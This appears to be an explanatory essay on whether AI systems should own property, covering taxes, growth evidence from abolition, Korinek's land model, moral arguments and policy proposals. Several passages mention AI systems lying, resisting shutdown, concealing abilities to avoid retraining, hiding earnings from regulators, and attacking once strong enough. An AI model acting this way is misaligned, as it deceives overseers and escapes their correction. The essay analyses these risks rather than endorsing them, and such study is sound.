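AI owners could reduce the human share by changing the tax laws, without seizing any property. Suppose people receive 28 percent of all income, and a new law taxes all income at 30 percent and divides the revenue equally among all people and AI systems. If there are a thousand AI systems for each person, people get back about 0.1 percent of the revenue, and their share of income falls to 19.6 percent.

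Land taxes could be more dangerous for people with modest savings. Consider a household that receives $50,000 a year from shares and pays a land tax of $5,000, equal to the yearly rental value of its plot. If data centers bid up rents by 10 percent a year while the household's income grows by 5 percent, the tax will take all of that income after about 50 years. A tax on energy could have the same effect. A household whose income was indexed to rents would never reach that point.

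Assadi's fear of a general collapse offers less protection against heavy taxes, which do not destroy an economy the way War Communism did. He describes property in the high-tax Nordic countries as extremely secure. A tax designed to squeeze people out could leave every property title valid and still give AI investors enough reason to invest.

AI owners might oppose such taxes out of self-interest. Rich AI owners would lose money under the equal payout, and any that held land would pay the land tax. An AI system that newer models had overtaken would live on its savings, much like a human owner, so it would have reason to resist taxes aimed at owners who no longer worked. Salib and Goldstein note that few governments tax foreign companies and immigrants so heavily that their property rights become worthless, even though these groups have few or no political rights. But those groups can often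 leave, and the country would then lose their business or labor. People who owned capital but could not work would have less to bargain with.

### Buying the means to change the law

Wealth could also make AI systems strong enough to stop needing the law. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AI owners could buy weapons, political influence, or the computing power to make themselves more capable. A system that traded peacefully while it was moderately strong might attack once it could win while losing almost nothing. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib agrees that his and Goldstein's model does not cover AI systems with nothing to fear from humans.

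Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AI systems duties along with rights. AI systems might have to accept human oversight of any improvement to their own abilities, stay out of weapons and politics, and report how they used their computing power. The penalty for a violation would depend on how much power the violation helped the system gain, since it might cause no immediate damage. They also advise against giving AI systems a right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. Property would make these rules easier to enforce in one respect, because a court could fine an AI system that owned assets.

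The rules would matter most when AI systems were richest, and by then the state might depend on AI systems for revenue and policing. People might also break the bargain, since a legislature that had granted AI systems property could take it back and would be more tempted to do so as AI wealth grew. An AI system that expected this would again have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein answer that people would lose the gains from future trade if they confiscated AI property, but this argument is weaker if people have little left to sell.

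### When would a smaller share be safer?

Suppose AI systems would take everything with probability *q* if they could not own property, and with a lower probability *p* if they could. Without AI ownership, people keep the whole economy unless the AI systems take it. With AI ownership, they keep a share *s* unless the same thing happens. Their expected share is higher with AI ownership if

*s* × (1 − *p*) > 1 − *q*

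If AI ownership cut the risk from 10 to 2 percent, people would have to keep at least 92 percent of the economy to come out ahead. If it cut the risk from 50 to 10 percent, 56 percent would be enough. In the earlier leakage example, people kept 93 percent with a 1 percent leak, which would be enough in both cases, and 50 percent with a 10 percent leak, which would be too little in either.

These probabilities are invented, and in an average, losing everything counts as only twice as bad as losing half. Most people would give up more than the formula implies to avoid being left with nothing, especially if having nothing meant death.

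AI ownership would be a poor choice if developers could already make AI systems do what people wanted, because it would reduce the human share of output without making the rest of that share much safer. It would also be a poor choice if one system could win a war with few losses. The case for it is strongest when many AI systems have goals that people did not choose, none could win alone, and their wealth is intertwined with human wealth under courts that they also need to settle their own disputes. These conditions would have to hold before AI systems became strong enough to ignore the law, and for as long as people depended on their property for income.

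## Could a smaller share of a larger economy leave humans better off?

AI ownership might still make people richer if their property were safe and it expanded the economy by more than it reduced their share. Salib and Goldstein argue that it would do so in *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, an essay for the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing the gains from AI. They compare a company's ownership of an AGI and its earnings to slavery and serfdom, which made owners rich and the economy around them poorer.

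### The growth argument

Unfree workers have little reason to work hard, because someone else takes the extra output. Salib and Goldstein expect an AGI with its own goals to shirk for the same reason. It would also have little reason to invent anything, and the lack of inventions could reduce output far more than the shirking. Economists who model AI predict modest growth if AI systems invent little, and explosive growth if they do research, especially research on AI.

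Owners would also put AGIs in the wrong jobs. OpenAI might not let its best models work as researchers at Anthropic, even if they would be most valuable there. An AGI that never receives a wage offer can't use wages to learn where it is needed. An AGI without property or contract rights can't pay damages or make a binding deal.

An owner could try to force good work out of an AGI with surveillance and threats. Salib and Goldstein doubt this would work, partly because AGIs would be harder to watch and punish than people, and partly because no owner can gather all the scattered knowledge that market prices convey. They propose letting AGIs keep some of their earnings instead, perhaps with a share going to the developer.

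### What happened when unfree workers gained their freedom

The best evidence comes from Russia, which freed its serfs in 1861. *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (Markevich and Zhuravskaya, 2017) compared development before and after the reform in provinces with many serfs and provinces with few. Abolition raised Russia's GDP by 17.7 percent and its industrial output by 37 percent, according to the final results as summarized in the American Economic Association's *This land is my land* (2018).

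The main cause seems to have been the end of a "ratchet effect". A serf who brought in a large harvest could expect the landlord to demand more the next year. Emancipation fixed the payments, so peasants could keep whatever they grew beyond them. Markevich and Zhuravskaya found that farm productivity rose only in provinces where landlords had been unable to commit to stable demands, apparently because serfs elsewhere had already worked well enough before they were freed.

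The American evidence supports the argument less well. In *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025) modeled the US economy in 1860 and then removed slavery from the model. GDP rose by 9.1 percent, and the welfare of the freed workers rose by about 1,200 percent. The welfare of workers who were already free fell by 0.7 percent, because newly freed people moved into the more attractive places and occupations and lowered wages there. Slaveholders lost all their profits from slavery.

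Hornbeck and Logan (2025), in *One Giant Leap*, conclude that emancipation reduced output. They still value emancipation as equivalent to a 4 to 35 percent rise in national productivity, because enslaved people no longer suffered the enormous harms of forced labor. That gain went to the people who were freed and gave others no additional goods to consume.

In the comparison with AI, people correspond to the slaveholders and the free workers, and both groups lost in Allen and colleagues' model. But the model compares two economies at a single point in time, so it leaves out any extra invention, which much of the growth argument depends on.

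Planned economies are a looser comparison. Salib and Goldstein cite the economist János Kornai for the finding that East German energy workers were less than half as productive as West German ones. The gap was wider in manufacturing, where *Comparative Productivity in East and West German Manufacturing Before Reunification* puts East German value added per hour in 1987 at 28.6 percent of the West German level. But East Germans earned wages, and their factories also suffered from old equipment and limited foreign trade, so the lack of a free labor market can explain only part of the gap.

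Salib and Goldstein also write that private plots, on about 3 percent of Soviet sown land, grew roughly 40 to 60 percent of the nation's food. That range is accurate only for certain foods. According to *The Private Sector in Soviet Agriculture* (1969), private producers supplied 64 percent of the potatoes in 1966, 66 percent of the eggs, 43 percent of the vegetables, 40 percent of the meat and 39 percent of the milk. In the late 1960s, private production made up about 30 percent of the value of all farm output. Private cows and hens also ate feed from land outside the plots, so the 3 percent figure understates the land that private production used.

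### Would trained systems work harder for pay?

Developers would not need to pay an AI system if they could choose its goals, which landlords could not do with serfs. Salib and Goldstein therefore assume that AGIs will be partly misaligned. They point out that current models sometimes lie, resist shutdown and hide what they can do.

In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested whether offers of money or threats affect how well models perform. They gave five models 198 science questions and 100 engineering questions, and asked each question 25 times under every condition. Some prompts promised a tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars, and others threatened to punch the model or shut it down. Neither tips nor threats made a meaningful difference overall, although results on single questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35.

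This is weak evidence about AGIs because the models had no way to collect or spend a tip, are now old, and probably had no reason to hold back on exam questions. Still, while economists take it for granted that people respond to pay, someone would have to show that trained systems do.

The ratchet effect applies better to AI. A model that reveals an unexpected ability may face retraining or tighter limits, so a model with aims of its own has a reason to conceal what it can do. Developers might remove that reason without letting the model own anything, by credibly promising not to punish it for revealing an ability. Some landlords similarly got good work by keeping their demands stable.

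Copies of an AI model would complicate the incentives if they shared their assets. Russia's later land reform gave land to village communes, many of which periodically redistributed it among households, and this canceled almost half of the benefit of emancipation. Similarly, if a million copies of a model shared one bank account, a copy that worked harder would gain a millionth of what it added, unless it cared about the other copies as much as about itself.

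### How much growth would pay for half the economy?

Suppose AI ownership raises output once, by a fraction *x*, and growth then continues at its old rate. People neither gain nor lose if AI systems receive *x*/(1 + *x*) of the larger total.

| Comparison | Rise in output | Largest AI share that leaves people no worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery removed from the model of the US economy in 1860 | 9.1% | 8% |
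| Abolition of Russian serfdom | 17.7% | 15% |
| Russia in 1913, if it had freed the serfs in 1820 | About 50% | 33% |
| East German manufacturing raised to West German output per hour | 250% | 71% |

The estimate for 1913 comes from Markevich and Zhuravskaya's 2017 draft and depends on strong assumptions. These comparisons may understate the stakes of AGI, because serfs were only 43 percent of the rural population of European Russia in 1858, while AGIs could do nearly all the work. Scaling the 17.7 percent gain up to a workforce entirely of serfs gives roughly 41 percent, enough to leave humans no worse off if AIs received 29 percent of output.

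In Salib and Goldstein's example, AI systems consume half of all resources. Output would then have to double for humans to have as much as before, a far larger increase than any estimate of the effect of emancipation. The example therefore depends on faster growth year after year, but the historical studies they cite mostly measure a rise in the level of output.

If growth does speed up permanently, people break even once

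years = ln 2 / ln[(1 + faster growth rate)/(1 + slower growth rate)]

have passed. That takes about 72 years if AI ownership raises growth from 3 to 4 percent, and about 16 years if it raises growth from 10 to 15 percent.

People would have been poorer in every year before that date. Their total income since the start would catch up with what they would otherwise have earned only after about 97 years in the slow case and 22 in the fast one. In the slow case, most of the adults who accepted the smaller share would die before then.

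### What if the AI share keeps rising?

If AI systems saved more than people, their share of output would keep rising past half. In the table, AI systems start with half of output, and the human share then falls by a constant percentage each year. The economy grows by 15 percent a year with AI ownership and by 10 percent without it.

| Yearly fall in the human share | Growth of human income | Years until people are better off than without AI ownership |
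|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 16 |
| 2% | 12.7% | 29 |
| 4% | 10.4% | 191 |
| 6% | 8.1% | Never |
| 14% | −1.1% | Never |

If the economy grows by 15 percent a year when AI systems own assets and 10 percent when they don't, AI ownership leaves people richer in the long run only if their share shrinks by less than about 4.3 percent a year (1 − 1.10/1.15), which is close to the difference between the two growth rates. If their share shrinks by 6 percent a year, they still get richer, but more slowly than if AI systems had owned nothing. If it shrinks by more than 13 percent a year, they get poorer each year.

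Faster growth also cannot make up for a permanently smaller share indefinitely, because growth must slow when the economy reaches physical limits. Suppose output can grow at most 1,000-fold, and AI systems take a permanent half share. People are then better off with AI ownership from about year 16 to year 65. After that they are permanently worse off, because they have half of the maximum output, and without AI ownership they would have had all of it by about year 73. AI ownership would still be worthwhile for people if AI systems with property found ways to raise the limit, or if people cared much more about the next 50 years than about later centuries.

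### Competing for land and energy

The limits matter sooner if people and AI systems need the same scarce things. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) treats people and machines in the same way. Both absorb resources, supply work, and increase when they absorb more than they need to maintain themselves. Korinek told the Darden School of Business that people consume food and machines absorb electricity, "but the basic economic function is the same."

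Korinek's simplest version has one product, made with labor and a fixed resource *T*, such as land:

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, A_h and A_m are the amounts of work each can do, and α is the share of output that goes to landowners. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 people and 100 plots of land, and α is one half. Maintaining a machine takes 1 unit of output a year, and a person needs 0.25. The number of machines grows until another one would produce only enough to cover its upkeep.

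| | No machines | Machines do 10 times a person's work | Machines do 100 times a person's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Upkeep of the machines | 0 | 240 | 2,499 |
| Human wages | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Rent on the land | 50 | 250 | 2,500 |
| Human income if people own all the land | 100 | 260 | 2,501 |
| Human income if people own a tenth of it | 55 | 35 | 251 |
| Human income if people own none of it | 50 | 10 | 1 |

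The 100 people need 25 units in total to survive, so those without land starve in both economies with machines. A year's wage rents one plot without machines, a 25th of a plot with machines, and a 2,500th with the better machines.

Landowners do very well. If people go from owning all the land to owning a tenth of it, their income falls from 100 to 35 with the weaker machines but rises to 251 with the stronger ones. A smaller share can therefore leave people worse off at one level of technology and much better off at another.

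When people own everything, machines receive only their upkeep. Korinek notes that one can describe such machines either as property or as "emancipated but broke". Davidson expects subsistence wages to lead to this outcome. Once machines own some of the land, they receive part of the rent and can increase in number at people's expense.

Korinek's main result is bleak. If machines keep getting more productive, human wages and the human population both shrink toward zero, unless one of three conditions is met:

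- AI systems have no property rights, so people receive all the rent.
- The scarce resources that people need are worthless to AI systems.
- AI systems cannot do without something that only human labor can provide.

In the example, however, people who kept a constant tenth of the land would grow richer as machines improved. They could even farm it themselves instead of renting it out. For the population to die out, people would have to keep losing land as well as wages. That could happen if they sold plots to pay for food, if taxes forced them to sell, or if more patient AI owners gradually bought them out. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, lists greater patience and higher productivity among the ways AI systems could accumulate resources within the law, and brute force among the ways outside it.

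Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, offers horses as a precedent. Horses and people lived in symbiosis for centuries, until tractors made horses useless on farms and their numbers collapsed. But horses owned no property, so the comparison fits people who live only on wages better than it fits people who own land or shares.

Korinek also cites the rising price of land in Silicon Valley and the amount of output that machines already absorb as early signs of competition, but neither shows that people are losing resources to AI systems. Building restrictions also raise land prices in Silicon Valley. Korinek calculates that machines absorbed 18 percent of US GDP in 2018, against 68 percent for human consumption, but that 18 percent is investment, and people own nearly all of what it buys.

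Salib and Goldstein rely on the third condition in Korinek's list. When a reader asked whether AGIs with property rights would soon own everything, they pointed to comparative advantage and to "cost disease", the tendency of spending to shift toward whatever remains hard to produce as other things get cheaper. If human performances or human care stayed scarce, people might spend a growing share of their money on them. But if AIs did not want these things, the money would only pass from one person to another. To keep the human share from shrinking, people would have to sell something to AIs that own assets.

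### Rank and political influence

Some goods, such as seafront plots and Vermeer paintings, stay scarce however productive machines become, because people value them for being rare or better than what others have. When supply is fixed, what buyers get depends on their share of the money being spent, so a smaller share of wealth can mean an absolute loss.

In the scenario where human wealth grows 66-fold over 30 years while the human share falls to 28 percent, people would end up with 28 percent of seafront plots if AI systems spent the same fraction of their wealth on them as people did. If AI systems bought none, people would keep every plot and compete only with one another, as they do now. Similarly, a family's status would not fall just because all human fortunes shrank relative to AI wealth, unless people started comparing themselves with AI owners as well as with other families.

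Under the formula economists commonly use for well-being, scarce goods would have to account for more than about 77 percent of what people care about to leave them worse off than they were at the start. If scarce goods account for a fifth and ordinary goods for the rest, well-being is 66^0.8 × 0.28^0.2, or about 22 times its starting level. The formula assumes that a person can make up for less of one thing with more of another, which is reasonable for sea views but not for food.

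Political influence also depends partly on rank. If AI owners paid for 72 percent of political advertising, people could spend 66 times as much as before and still be heard far less. Elections limit this effect as long as only humans can vote. But losing influence is more dangerous than losing a sea view, because people who cannot defend the laws on property and taxes may lose their income too.

Some people would object even if their income were safe. A commenter who debated this with Barnett argued that people want freedom and autonomy as well as wealth, and might end up in a comfortable cage they could never leave.

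### Is a smaller human share bad in itself?

Barnett thinks people could live well with a smaller share of the economy. Barnett wants to prevent violent disempowerment, in which AI systems kill people or steal what they own. In peaceful disempowerment, people lose much of their relative wealth, prestige and power but live well alongside AI systems, as many aristocrats did after the Industrial Revolution.

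Barnett's moral case begins with a comparison to children, whom parents allow to grow up, gain legal freedom and perhaps become powerful. If an AI system had a similarly sophisticated mind, Barnett doesn't think that running on a computer would be a good reason to refuse it the same freedom. Barnett leans toward preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters morally is whether beings get what they want. On that view, an AI system with complex preferences would have its own claim to resources.

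In another of Barnett's examples, genetic engineers design people to serve their parents and rewrite the wishes of anyone who develops other aims. Most people would be horrified, yet Barnett thinks AI researchers mean something very similar by alignment. The example is weaker if the engineers never have to rewrite anyone's wishes, because a being that has only ever wanted to serve gets what it wants by serving. A preference utilitarian would have trouble explaining the harm in that case, though someone who values freedom for its own sake would still object.

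Christiano understands the appeal of letting machines own part of the future, but warns that this generosity is a human preference, and that people should not expect AI systems to share it automatically, any more than bacteria or corporations do. If AI owners valued nothing that humans care about, even a peaceful transfer of wealth to them could permanently waste much of the future's potential.

Barnett doubts that advanced AI systems would all pursue goals as dull as making paperclips or calculating digits of pi. Consciousness seems to be common among animals, which suggests to Barnett that it is useful and might also arise in machines that behave similarly. But an AI system could have complex goals and feel nothing, and nobody has a reliable test for whether it feels anything.

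The commenter who feared the cage also used preference utilitarianism against Barnett, arguing that most people probably want their own descendants to run the future and that this wish counts too. The commenter added that AI systems with rights could multiply until everyone was poor. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, similarly warns that a population will probably grow to the limit of its resources if every new member can draw on a common pool.

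Barnett replied that human population growth raises the same problem, only more slowly. A population growing by 1 percent a year would be more than 10^43 times as large after 10,000 years. A population cap could apply to both people and AI systems, and secure property would discourage people from creating minds they could not afford. The commenter was not persuaded, because whoever creates a new mind may leave society to pay for most of what it uses. The difficulty is also moral, because if every copy has an equal claim, anyone with enough computers can outweigh humanity by making more.

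The studies of American slavery show that whether an economic change counts as a gain can depend heavily on whose interests are included. Output fell after emancipation, but Hornbeck and Logan find a large overall gain when they include the harm enslaved people had suffered. Only what people receive matters if AI systems can't suffer, but if they can, a full account might favor giving them property even if people consumed less as a result.

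The break-even calculation can take these views into account. Let *v* be the moral value of a dollar that AI systems spend, compared with a dollar that people spend. If AI systems take half of output, the average dollar of output is worth (1 + *v*)/2 as much as before. At *v* = 1 there is no loss to make up. In the fast case, where growth rises from 10 to 15 percent, breaking even takes about six and a half years at *v* = 0.5 and 16 years at *v* = 0. If AI spending did as much harm as human spending did good, *v* would be −1, and no rate of growth would be enough to break even.

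## Which policies could hold up the human share?

A government could preserve a large human share of the economy by restricting what AI systems own, taxing what they earn, or giving people more assets. Proposals often mix taxes on AI systems, which raise the human share, with taxes on rich people that fund everyone else's income, which leave it unchanged. The table assumes the government can enforce each policy.

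| Policy | Human share | Spread among people | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI ownership | Stays near 100% if owners keep real control | No change | Slower if AI systems work better for pay |
| Cap on AI holdings | Cannot fall below a set level | No change | Slower once AI systems reach the cap |
| Spending requirement for AI owners | Falls more slowly | Little change | Slower, because AI owners save less |
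| Part of AI earnings owed to creators | Falls more slowly or levels off | Favors developers' shareholders | Little change if shareholders reinvest |
| Tax on AI returns, paid to everyone | Share of income levels off above zero | More equal | Slower |
| Consumption tax, paid to everyone | Little change | More equal | Little change |
| Land tax, paid to everyone | Rises slightly | More equal | Little change |
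| Basic capital or a public fund | No change at first | More equal | Depends on how the state pays for it |

### Limits on what AI systems own

A ban on AI ownership would be the simplest way to keep the human share near 100 percent. The personhood laws in four states already stop AI systems from holding legal title there, but not from running a company that nobody owns. To prevent that, a government could make every company name the people, governments or charities that ultimately own it, even through a chain of other companies. If a company could not name any, its assets could go to the public, much as the property of a dissolved company already goes to the Crown under English law.

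*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register that would help. Every AI agent or robot above a certain size would have an "activity passport" recording its legal owner, where it operates, how much energy and computing it uses, and what it produces. The owner would pay any tax due, and the machine would have no rights. But listing a company as the owner is not enough if nobody owns the company, or if two companies own each other.

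No register would show that an AI system effectively controls someone's assets, because the owner's name would be correct. An inspector could test for this by, for example, asking the owner to move a tenth of the money to another bank without the system's help.

A cap on AI ownership would let AI systems own something, which might give them a reason to work and to respect property. A per-system cap would need a rule for copies, because if each system could own up to $1 million, a million copies of one model could own $1 trillion. A cap on all AI-owned wealth, say 10 percent of total wealth, would avoid this problem, but a regulator would have to decide how much each system could own, and any system near its limit would have a reason to hide its earnings.

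Trammell and Patel suggest a minimum spending rate for individuals, so that the biggest savers' wealth could not outgrow everyone else's. A government could apply the same rule to AI owners, but it would have to set the minimum as a fraction of returns, not of wealth. If capital earns 25 percent a year and people spend 40 percent of their returns, human wealth grows by 15 percent a year. An AI owner that spent only 5 percent of its wealth each year, the American minimum for foundations, would grow its wealth by 20 percent.

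Foundations can also largely avoid their minimum payout requirement, as Trammell and Patel point out. They can give the money to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account with no payout deadline. An AI owner could similarly pay another AI-owned company, or train a better version of itself and count that as spending. Only payments that ended up with people would protect the human share, and a rule requiring those would in effect be a tax.

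A rule that AI systems owe their creators a fixed percentage of their earnings might be easier to enforce, because the creators would have a financial reason to look for hidden income. In the earlier leakage example, AI systems passed 30 percent of their new wealth to people, and the human share settled at 75 percent. But AI systems may increasingly create other AI systems. If a system owes 30 percent to its maker, and the maker is an AI system that owes 30 percent to people, people get 9 percent. With one more generation of AI systems, they get less than 3 percent. To prevent this, the law would have to make every system pay its original human creators directly. Even then, the money would go to the developers' shareholders and not to everyone.

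### How a tax on AI returns offsets faster saving

In the earlier example, AI systems and people earn the same return, but AI systems reinvest everything they keep and people spend 40 percent, so the human share of wealth shrinks toward zero. If the government taxes AI returns and pays the money to people, the long-run result depends on what people do with it.

| Tax on AI returns | Human share of wealth if people spend the payments | If people save 60% of the payments | If the payments are assets that nobody may sell |
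|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 17% | 25% |
| 20% | 0% | 38% | 50% |
| 30% | 0% | 64% | 75% |
| 40% | Stays where it was | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The shares stop moving when both groups' wealth grows at the same rate. In the last column, where people still spend 40 percent of the income from their new assets, that happens when

1 − *t* = 0.6 + *t* × (AI wealth / human wealth)

where *t* is the tax rate. At a rate of 20 percent, the two groups end up with equal wealth. The human share in this column is simply the tax rate divided by the fraction of returns that people spend.

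Even if people spent every payment, a 20 percent tax would guarantee them at least a fifth of all income, because they would receive a fifth of what AI systems earned. But they would eventually own almost nothing and depend entirely on the tax. The tax would at least delay this. If capital earned 25 percent a year, the tax would cut AI systems' growth advantage over people from 10 percentage points a year to 5, so AI systems would take about twice as long to own half of all wealth.

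The tax would slow the economy's long-run growth from 25 to 20 percent a year, since AI systems would have less to reinvest. People would still be better off, because without the tax their income would grow by only 15 percent a year.

### Korinek and Lockwood's harvest

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask which tax rate would be best for people if an AI entity owned all the capital. In their model, the entity spends a constant fraction of output on its own goals, the government taxes the rest, and people live on the revenue. They compare the entity's capital to a growing tree, where a larger harvest gives people more now but leaves less to grow.

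If people value consumption by its logarithm, the best tax rate equals the rate at which they discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4 percent a year. This is higher than it sounds, because the tax applies to capital as well as profit. If 100 of capital becomes 120 after the entity's own spending, a 4 percent tax takes 4.8, or about a quarter of the gain.

The best tax rate in Korinek and Lockwood's example is sensitive to how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. If they disliked it more, they would want to enjoy more of their future riches early, and the best rate would rise to about 11 percent. That tax would take roughly two-thirds of the gain and cut the growth of capital from 15 to 7 percent a year. The 4 percent tax would raise less revenue at first but more after about 14 years.

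The AI entity in this model always pays the tax. It cannot move abroad, hide its capital or lobby for a lower rate, and the tax does not change how much it saves. The model is therefore more useful for estimating how much tax people might want to collect than how much they could collect.

Korinek and Lockwood think corporate income taxes could be a starting point, since they already apply to nonhuman legal entities. But companies can deduct the falling value of their equipment and interest on their debts. These deductions roughly exempt the ordinary return on capital, which a tax on AIs that own assets would need to cover.

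### Slower growth and mobile capital

Trammell and Patel favor a high, progressive tax on capital, although they expect it to harm growth more than it would today. Long-run growth now depends mainly on labor-saving technology, so a lower saving rate does not permanently reduce the growth rate. After full automation, machines could build more machines without waiting for workers, and every dollar not saved would slow that process. But the state would no longer have to let people keep much of their income to encourage hard work, which would be a new advantage of taxing the rich.

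Taxes on large inheritances would probably do less to discourage saving. Around half of what people leave behind is money they did not get to spend because they died earlier than they had planned for. These taxes would have little effect on AIs that own assets, since AIs need not die. They could even lower the human share by shrinking human fortunes, unless whoever received the revenue saved it. A tax on bequests to AI systems would be more useful.

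The harder problem is that capital can leave. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries who sends all new investment to one after the other raises its tax. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital after around a decade at a return of 5 percent, but within a year at a return of 100 percent. Robot factories would also no longer need skilled workers nearby, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or outer space.

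Today, large countries can pressure tax havens. A 2010 US law threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from the United States unless they reported their American account holders, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. After full automation, a haven that attracted enough capital might outgrow the rest of the world combined, and could then threaten anyone who tried to sanction it. Trammell and Patel therefore think a tax on capital would need strong international agreement. They have some hope that AI could help by detecting violations quickly and making threats of punishment credible.

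AI owners might be even harder to tax than human owners. A country can tax its residents' foreign income without driving most of them away, because people care where they live. An AI system could avoid such a tax by moving itself along with its money.

### Why consumption and land taxes may not reach AI owners

Governments will need new revenue if wages collapse, whoever owns the machines. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on labor can raise, as a fraction of output:

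labor share / (1 + ε × labor share)

where ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46 percent of output when labor earns 60 percent of income, but less than 10 percent when labor earns 10 percent.

One proposal would first replace labor taxes with consumption taxes, which do not discourage saving if the rate stays constant. A tax that doubles all prices halves what a $1 million fortune can buy, whether its owner spends it now or invests it and spends the proceeds later. Raising all of today's US tax revenue this way would require a rate of about 37.5 percent.

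If AI owners buy only chips and power stations, a tax on consumer goods falls entirely on people. Paying the revenue out equally would then shift money from richer to poorer people, but none from AI systems to people. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore turn to taxes on AI-owned capital once AI systems absorb a large part of output for their own purposes.

Taxes on tokens, the units of text or other data that AI models process, have the same limit. Korinek and Lockwood would apply them only to final consumers at first, to avoid making AI more expensive for businesses. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also argues for them only in the period before AI replaces human labor entirely. Such taxes could replace lost payroll tax revenue but would not stop AI owners from accumulating capital.

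Land taxes avoid both main drawbacks of capital taxes, because nobody can stop producing land or take it abroad. But a tax on natural resources can never raise more than those resources earn, because nobody would want to own a plot if the tax on it exceeded its rent. Trammell and Patel estimate that these earnings are no more than about 5 percent of income today. They expect this share to rise eventually, if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but perhaps not for a long time.

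The effect of a land tax on the human share depends on who owns the land. If AI systems owned 70 percent of it, a tax that took all the rent would move at most 3.5 percent of total income from AI systems to people. The remaining rent, 1.5 percent of total income, would only pass from some people to others. Korinek and Lockwood suggest looking beyond land to other things in fixed supply, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbits and rare earth deposits, and to monopoly profits. The state could in principle tax nearly all of these returns without discouraging production, if it could tell them apart from ordinary profits.

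### Taxing owners or slowing automation

A government could instead slow automation to protect wages, but allowing it and sharing the owners' gains through taxes usually leaves more for everyone. Suppose automation would raise output from 100 to 200 and cut wages from 60 to 20. If the government blocked it, workers would keep their 60 and owners their 40. If the government allowed it, taxed the owners' 180 at 40 percent, and gave workers the revenue, workers would have 92 and owners 108. Any tax rate above about 22 percent would leave workers better off than blocking automation.

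Korinek and Lockwood reach a similar conclusion for the period when people are still the main consumers. They would tax a robot that cleans someone's home but not one that works in a factory, because taxing the factory robot reduces what the economy can produce. The transition may be an exception. Syed and colleagues cite research showing that taxing robots can be worthwhile as long as displaced workers cannot easily move to other jobs. Their own scheme would charge firms more for replacing workers than for helping workers do their jobs. It would apply nine adjustments to a base rate, for things such as retraining and market concentration, and firms would have reason to dispute each one.

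Slowing automation also only postpones the problem. Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to keep labor indispensable forever by steering technology, because the incentive to replace workers grows as their wages rise. However, the comparison favors taxes only if the state can collect them and pay out the revenue. Workers who gave up wages of 60 for a promise of 92 would lose badly if the promise were not kept.

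### Cash, funds and personal capital

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an article for Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare ways of distributing the gains by how much control each gives people over capital. Under a universal basic income, people receive cash and control capital only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate companies. A sovereign wealth fund, which holds assets for a whole country, also gives the state a shareholder's votes. Under universal basic capital, people own the shares themselves and receive the dividends.

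Trammell and Ho also consider giving each owner a switch that could shut down or even destroy some valuable equipment. Owners could then stop production, as workers do in a strike. Trammell and Ho acknowledge the immense risks of building such switches into critical infrastructure, and use the idea mainly to show how far such control could go.

Shares have an advantage over taxes when capital is mobile. A company that moves abroad may escape a tax, but it still owes its shareholders their part of any dividend. Public ownership could therefore partly substitute for an international tax agreement, as long as the company's new host country enforced foreigners' property rights.

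If people can buy shares with cash, the state may not need to choose for them. Trammell and Ho give several reasons it might do so anyway. People used to living on wages might save too little, and if a few owners came to control nearly everything, even those who had saved would be in danger. A large fund could also buy into private companies that small investors cannot invest in.

Transferring assets from some people to others does not immediately raise the human share, but it can help later if the new owners save more. A public fund that reinvested all its returns could keep the human share from vanishing, and unlike a family trust, it would give everyone a claim. Annual payouts would slow the fund's growth. If capital earned 25 percent a year and the fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, it would grow more slowly than AI owners that paid out nothing, and its share of capital would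 gradually shrink.

### Schemes in 2025 and 2026

Congress enacted a small form of basic capital, called Trump Accounts, in July 2025. The federal government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028 whose family signs up. The money goes into stock index funds, and the child generally cannot withdraw it before the year they turn 18. By then the deposit would grow to about $2,400 at a return of 5 percent a year, or about $12,400 at 15 percent, and neither amount would replace a wage.

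The largest formal proposal is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which independent senator Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax, payable in stock, that would give the public half of each AI company with annual sales above $200 million. A 5 percent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his Senate office. At that rate, paying $20,000 per person each year would require a fund about 19 times as large.

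The bill would put a seven-member commission in charge of the fund and let it vote the shares. Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, the fund would pay 5 percent of its market value to the Treasury each year. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the cash. If it sold 5 percent of its shares every year, its stake would shrink from half of the industry to a quarter in about 14 years. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would not have to bail them out, but the public would still bear half of any fall in their value.

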